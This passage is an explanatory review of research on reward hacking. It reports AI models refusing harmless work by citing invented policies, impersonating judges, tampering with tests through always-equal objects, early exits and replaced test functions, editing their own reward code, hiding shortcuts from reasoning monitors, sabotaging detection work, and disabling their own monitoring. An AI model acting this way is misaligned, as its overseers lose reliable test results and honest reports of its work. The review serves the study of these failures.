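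Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied requests that have no single correct answer. They trained small judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used them to train other models. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, the trained models scored well with the small judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

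gpt-oss-120b also gave high scores to the models trained with judges that reasoned first, which made this training seem to work much better. But one of those models, based on Llama 3.1, had learned to refuse harmless requests. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, it replied that platform policy forbade the task. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal and quoted an invented policy that banned this request. gpt-oss-120b still missed the trick after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it.

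The same Llama model beat the baseline in about 90 per cent of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test judged by GPT-4.1. A high score from a second, stronger judge is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned to exploit the first.

### A critic that argues against the answer

In debate, a second model helps the judge by looking for mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this in August on difficult mathematics problems. The generator, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own.

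In ordinary training, the judge read the solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate training, a critic first wrote an argument against the solution, and the judge read both. If six of the eight votes favoured the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The same model learned to be both generator and critic, and the judge was not trained.

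The researchers measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if its verdicts are always right and about 0 if they are no better than chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of these and 5 of the 30 wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.76. If training leads it to accept 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.20, even though the average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.96.

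In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily during ordinary training. The generator used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of answers contained this impersonation by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The judge also checked less, and its written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

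With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed steady for much longer. The gain in the generator's accuracy was small.

| Training | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic raised accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points, about 45 per cent of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas it declined in ordinary training. Developers who use a judge because they have no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

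The critic also learned to exploit the judge. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out some real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe, used bold type and capital letters to demand that the judge reject the solution. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle mistake.

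When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply brought the judge's accuracy almost back to the level that a stronger judge and a critic achieved without a reply.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because developers keep only the generator's first answer at deployment. However, the deployed model is the one that learned to bluff as a critic. The study measured whether its solutions were correct, not whether it bluffed in other situations.

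Two simpler changes did worse than ordinary training. Asking the judge to compare pairs of solutions led to faster exploitation, and requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Critics that did not train alongside the generator gave no improvement.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved judging in three of five combinations of models, even though the critic hadn't been trained for the role. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Such checks are harder on tasks without a definite answer, and Kenton and colleagues have yet to show that debate training helps on those tasks.

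### Predicting which loophole comes first

Developers could try to repair a judge before training, but they would need to know which of its flaws matter. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) presents a method for predicting this. It studies 14 known patterns that some judges accept as correct answers, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:".

Training can reward a pattern only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that follow the pattern, and f the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. Each training step in the study used 256 answers, so the expected number of rewarded uses per step is

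exposure = 256 × p × f.

In an invented example, one pattern appears in 4 per cent of a model's answers and the judge accepts it 30 per cent of the time, so its exposure is about 3.1. Another pattern appears in only 0.3 per cent of answers, but the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time, so its exposure is about 0.7. The method predicts that training will exploit the first pattern first, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it.

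The patterns were too rare in the original model to test this, appearing in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers planted them in the model's fine-tuning data at different rates, and varied the rates between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how easily it fooled the judge. They recorded each exposure before training. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In further tests, the researchers blocked one pattern or planted only two.

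| Runs | First loophole predicted by exposure | Predicted by the judge's error rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs with exploitation | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| One pattern blocked | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Only two patterns planted | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and gives an accepted answer more weight when the judge rejects most of the others. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the eight, the weight is √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), which is about 1.9 when q is 20 per cent and 0.7 when q is 65 per cent. A successful trick therefore changes the model much more on hard problems, where the judge accepts fewer answers.

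The method identifies the first loophole, but fixing it may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had prevailed in an earlier run, the model learned another within 10 or 20 further training steps. In some runs without blocking, the model later switched from the first pattern to one that fooled the judge more often.

All the results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and from patterns that the researchers knew and had planted. In three runs without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps, but this is limited reassurance because Ackermann and colleagues' models learned to use brackets and tags without any planting. The 14 patterns also exclude answers with real mathematical work, so this audit would not have listed the fluent mistakes that Wang found.

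### Bias that comes with better answers

A reward model learns from comparisons of answers that often come from the model it will later train, a weakness that a ready-made judge lacks. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how the answering model's habits can affect what the reward model learns.

Suppose a model gives some thorough answers that mention "AI" unnecessarily and some poor answers that don't mention it. Raters choose the thorough answers for their quality, but the data record only which answer they chose. The data therefore don't determine whether a reward model should value the quality or the word, much as a single rating of Lang and Forré's robot hand could not distinguish grasping the ball from being near it.

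Hahm and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model to link the word "AI" to better answers when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". GPT-4.1, instead of human raters, then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.2 per cent of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer contained "AI" and the rejected one did not. The reverse was true in 0.12 per cent.

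The researchers also surveyed people and found the same pattern (36.05 per cent against 1.31 per cent). Neither result means that the raters liked the word "AI". When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it preferred the version without "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time, but the reward model trained on the rankings gave the version with "AI" a higher score in 76.9 per cent of such pairs.

Further training then spread the bias. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.194 to 1.00 under both proximal policy optimisation, which uses the reward model, and direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on the comparisons. A third method generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model. Choosing the best of 16 raised the share from 0.20 to 0.60. Nine other biases also grew under this method, including sexist claims, promotion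 of Coca-Cola and statements favouring the model's own survival.

Hahm and colleagues also tested the two possible causes separately. In the first test, four independently built reward models gave lower scores to answers containing the word when the answers were otherwise similar. They still selected more answers containing it as the number of samples grew, because those answers were better. In the second test, the researchers used the biased reward model to train ordinary models without the planted link. Use of the word rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one model and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other. A biased reward model can therefore spread a bias by itself, though much less than when the trained model also links the bias to quality.

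Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share of biased ones from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent even when they were only slightly better than the unbiased ones, but did not raise it when they were no better.

Each remedy either failed to stop the bias or limited the gains in quality. Combining several reward models into one let the bias reach 100 per cent. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held it to 59 and 67 per cent, but the models trained with them beat the starting model in only 64 and 70 per cent of comparisons, against more than 90 per cent for models trained with the combined one. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly. Retraining worked because nearly all the new answers contained the word, so the word no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones.

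A detector that looked for two distinct groups of answers, one with higher rewards, had a false-positive rate of 56 per cent. Because the researchers used training to create the link between bias and quality, the experiments show what happens once such a link exists. It is not yet known whether ordinary training creates links strong enough to matter.

### Tampering without an aim

Hahm and colleagues distinguish alignment tampering from reward tampering by purpose. Alignment tampering manipulates the reward process to reinforce unwanted behaviour, whereas reward tampering does so to gain reward. Yet they say alignment tampering doesn't require the model to be aware of its training, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the model was trying to influence anyone. The fine-tuned model wrote its answers before the reward model existed, and it received no reward for skewing the comparisons.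 By Ward and colleagues' test, it did not intend the result, since nothing suggests it would have answered differently if the reward model had been certain to favour "AI" anyway.

If tampering is instead defined by its effects, as changing how judgments depend on the world beyond what the designers intended, it doesn't require an aim. The main experiment then qualifies, because the model's answers caused the reward model to give higher scores for an irrelevant word. The test with independent reward models doesn't qualify and is more accurately called "bias amplification", because the reward models' judgments stayed the same and were only used to select the better answers.

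The same definition also distinguishes between ways of exploiting a fixed judge. Stray brackets and fluent mistakes exploit errors the judge already makes, so they are specification gaming. The invented platform policy is closer to tampering because it gives the judge a false rule to apply, much as Wei and colleagues' prosecutor misstated the standard of proof. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead puts all manipulation of a judge in one category and reward tampering, along with rewritten tests and exploited logs, in another.

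The choice of word affects where developers look for the cause. Developers who watch a model for signs of a plan would miss an accidental link between bias and quality, but they could find it by comparing answers that differ only in the suspected bias. Someone may also create the link on purpose, for example to promote a brand, and would need to influence only a small part of the data. In Hahm and colleagues' tests, the bias spread when 5 per cent of the comparisons paired a biased preferred answer with an unbiased rejected one.

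## Coding agents, altered tests and hidden shortcuts

Unlike an AI judge, a test suite can't be swayed by a confident tone. Each test calls part of a program with a known input and compares the result with the expected one, so the suite is a sensor for code. The intended outcome is a program that does what its developers asked, and the observation is a list of passes and failures.

Tests can measure too little, as in the function-correctness dataset, where a function that doubles its input passes the tests for a function that adds. A coding agent may also be able to interfere with the tests, because its code often runs on the same computer as they do. Suppose a test checks that add(2, 3) returns 5. An agent could pass it in several ways without writing a function that adds.

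| What the agent does | Why the test passes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a function that always returns 5 | The answer is right in the one case tested | Gaming without tampering |
| Returns an object programmed to count as equal to anything | The comparison always comes out true | Tampering |
| Ends the program early with the code for "success" | The comparison never runs, so nothing fails | Tampering |
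| Replaces the test with a line that prints a message | Nothing is left that could fail | Tampering |

The last three count as tampering because the results would look equally good however badly the program worked.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it or have another model read it. This gives developers a second sensor, which can show how the agent went about the task. Rewards based on test results can't show this because they check only the outcome, as Wang and colleagues point out. Written reasoning is informative only as long as what the model writes depends on what it does.

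### From flattery to reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that had learned mild specification gaming would later tamper with its own reward. They trained an Anthropic model on a sequence of tasks that allowed increasingly serious gaming, rewarding it first for matching a user's political views, then for overpraising a user's work, and then for altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks counted as finished.

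The researchers used the last task only as a test and didn't train the model on it. The model could read and edit what looked like the code that computed its reward, but the researchers had asked it to do something else. It edited the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 1 in 730. In 7 of those cases, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model without the earlier training never edited the reward code in 100,000 attempts. The trained model's rate would have produced about 137 edits in that many attempts, so chance can't explain the difference.

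Training the model to stop gaming the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Adding ordinary training against harmful behaviour did not prevent it either. The researchers had invented every task and given the model access to the reward code. Their experiment shows that tampering can develop from milder gaming, at a low rate, in a model that is now old.

### Cheating on real training tasks

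In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues moved closer to ordinary practice by using coding tasks from the training of Anthropic's own models. They chose tasks they knew were open to cheating and told the model about the tricks beforehand, either in its instructions or through invented documents. The tricks were the object that equals anything, the early exit, and a file that makes the testing software report every test as passed.

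The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks, although training had not directly rewarded this misbehaviour. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to share its developers' values. When they gave it work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

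A plausible explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which people who cheat often do other bad things. Rewarding a model for cheating may then strengthen the wider pattern. Three remedies reduced the spread:

- Preventing the cheating during training also prevented what followed from it.
- Safety training worked better when it covered varied situations. With chat-like prompts alone, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.
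- A line in the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated almost every time.

The last remedy, called inoculation prompting, fits the explanation, because a model that cheats with permission isn't disobeying anyone. But it doesn't make the tests any more reliable.

When the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, the models reliably learned to cheat but misbehaved more widely only in some runs. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, trained on a varied set of hackable coding tasks without any documents about the tricks, often cheated but showed almost no wider misbehaviour. In one environment where GPT-OSS couldn't overwrite the tests, it replaced the program that runs the computer's commands with a dummy that always reported success.

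In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a follow-up from August 2026, Anthropic trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 production environments known to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. They describe the model as willing to do harmful things for reward on its current task, but otherwise behaving as intended.

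*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly found that exploits transfer to new settings in "structured but limited ways". A model could also pass exploits on to other models trained on its outputs. Scores on standard performance measures sometimes held steady or improved as models learned the exploits, so a developer who watched only those scores could miss the problem.

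Together, these experiments are strong evidence that rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to cheat more, sometimes by much more harmful means. The evidence that such rewards make a model malicious in general is weaker, because that result has depended on which model researchers tested and perhaps on how they prepared it.

### Replacing the test function

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied how a model learns to alter its tests. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. An answer earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though nothing in their instructions suggested it.

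Both models went through the same three phases in each of five runs:

1. For about ten steps, they often rewrote the tests but gained little. Their new tests still made real checks, which their own solutions failed.
2. For about the next fifteen steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with lines that only printed a message. This earned full marks whatever the solution did.

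The models returned to cheating because it earned more reward. Phi-4-mini solved about 15 per cent of the test problems after training without access to the test function. If all its code compiled, honest work at that rate would earn an average of 0.5 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.95 points, whereas successfully rewriting the test function earns 3.5. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to cheating, but Llama 3.2, the weaker programmer, still did. Limiting how many correct solutions could influence each training step brought the cheating back sooner in both models. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker likewise abandons hard tasks for the delusion box sooner than easy ones.

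Wu and Tang's remedy looks for signs of cheating in the model's internal calculations. They wrote pairs of sentences from outside programming, one describing a shortcut and the other honest work. One pair was about closing support tickets without fixing the problem. The average difference between the model's internal responses to the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction. An attempt that lies further along this direction than others at the same problem loses reward. If r is the original reward and z is the number of standard deviations by which the attempt exceeds the average, the new reward for any positive z is

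r × (1 − α/(1 + e^−z)),

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

Setting α = 1 lowers the reward for a successful rewrite with z = 1 from 3.5 to about 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest solution that compiles but fails. Setting α = 2 lowers the rewrite's reward to about −1.6. This probably explains why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's rate of cheating from 84 to 25 per cent.

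The table gives the results after training. Wu and Tang measured cheating with the test function open to the model, and correct solutions with it locked.

| Training | Phi-4-mini cheated | Phi-4-mini solved | Llama 3.2 cheated | Llama 3.2 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test function open, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Open, penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Open, shortcut penalty (α = 2) | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
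| Test function locked | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Locking the test function during training worked best on every measure, even when the function was later left unlocked. Wu and Tang accept that restricting an agent's permissions is generally simpler than their remedy. They gave the models access on purpose to make cheating easy to study, and they don't claim that production systems are usually set up this way. MONA's short horizon would not have helped, because the model rewrites the tests and submits its solution in a single answer.

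The shortcut penalty is more relevant to tampering that developers can't block by locking a file. But the training lasted only 200 steps, and DeepMind's block-moving agent took time to find a way around its detector. Longer training could show whether a model learns to cheat without triggering the shortcut signal.

### Penalising what the model writes

Penalising a model for writing that it is about to cheat may look like an easy way to stop the cheating. Google did this by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), where a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning.

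Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of words related to cheating, fell by 61 per cent. But features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

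Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts early in the run, and that the 26 per cent rise was in the number of shortcuts. It would have taken 1,260 in a similar period at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 112 to about 459, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A developer who tracked only the model's words would have seen a large improvement.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop discussing shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the additional cheating.

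A simple calculation shows why penalizing reasoning that mentions a shortcut can change what a model writes more than what it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work earns an average reward of 0.3, a shortcut earns 1, and the penalty is 0.8.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1 |

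With the penalty, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, but silent cheating earns more than either. A larger penalty lowers only the reward for open cheating. Silent cheating is also easier to learn than honest work, because the model only has to leave out the sentence admitting what it did, whereas solving the problem may be beyond its ability.

To discourage silent cheating, developers have to detect it from something other than the agent's reasoning, such as its code. As with audits of the cleaning robot, the penalty works only if they catch enough cases, which here means more than 87.5 per cent.

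*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses this kind of incentive in general. When an agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches a violation, training can favour treating safety rules as obstacles. More training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor. According to Baum, better monitors help but lead to a contest in which even one loss for developers might be unacceptable.

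Google cites its accidental run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. This policy protects the reasoning as a sensor, and developers can still use what they read there to find and repair faulty tests. But Baum's analysis suggests a limit, because training can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward never evaluates the reasoning. For instance, a model might write that a test is probably mistaken and that changing it is therefore allowed. If the change earns reward, training reinforces both the argument and the change, and anyone reading the reasoning sees a justification that appears sincere.

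Even without such a penalty, models differ in how much they reveal. After training on hackable tasks, GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. Kimi K2.5 cheated on the same kinds of tasks but never explicitly wrote that it would. Cheng adds that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so a monitor that works for one developer's models may miss more in another's.

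By the end of Google's run, about 64 per cent of the model's shortcuts appeared in its reasoning, down from 89 per cent. The penalty had made the reasoning a less reliable guide for observers to what the model did, so this counts as tampering if judged by its effects.

### Planted opportunities and ordinary work

Most of this evidence comes from settings in which researchers created the opportunity to cheat or knew that it was there.

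| Evidence | Source of the opportunity |
|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues | Invented tasks, with reward code left open to editing |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Real training tasks chosen because they were hackable, with the tricks supplied |
| *Training a misaligned reward seeker* | Real training tasks chosen because they were hackable, followed by simulated tests |
| Wu and Tang | Access to the test function, granted on purpose |
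| Google | A mistake in an existing training run |

Cases have also arisen outside such experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that deployed agents had weakened their own monitoring and said it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Earlier, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026; roughly, "OpenAI and Anthropic's AI agents cheat far less than competitors"). These cases show that models take opportunities nobody planted, but we can't infer from individual incidents how often this happens.

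Tests built to tempt models measure how often they cheat, and the rates vary widely. The same article reports that Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, tested models in 25 scenarios in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. The rate was 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rates show that frequent cheating is not inevitable in a capable model.

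Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. When the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

A low rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a blogger writing as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1.

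On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent, well above their rates in Gray Swan's scenarios. Some of Fable 5.2's solutions used different numbers from those in its descriptions, which materially changed what the solutions did. The descriptions sounded honest, so peralice at first thought the graders had flagged these solutions wrongly. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it gives evaluators a good reason to check a model's descriptions of its code against the code itself.
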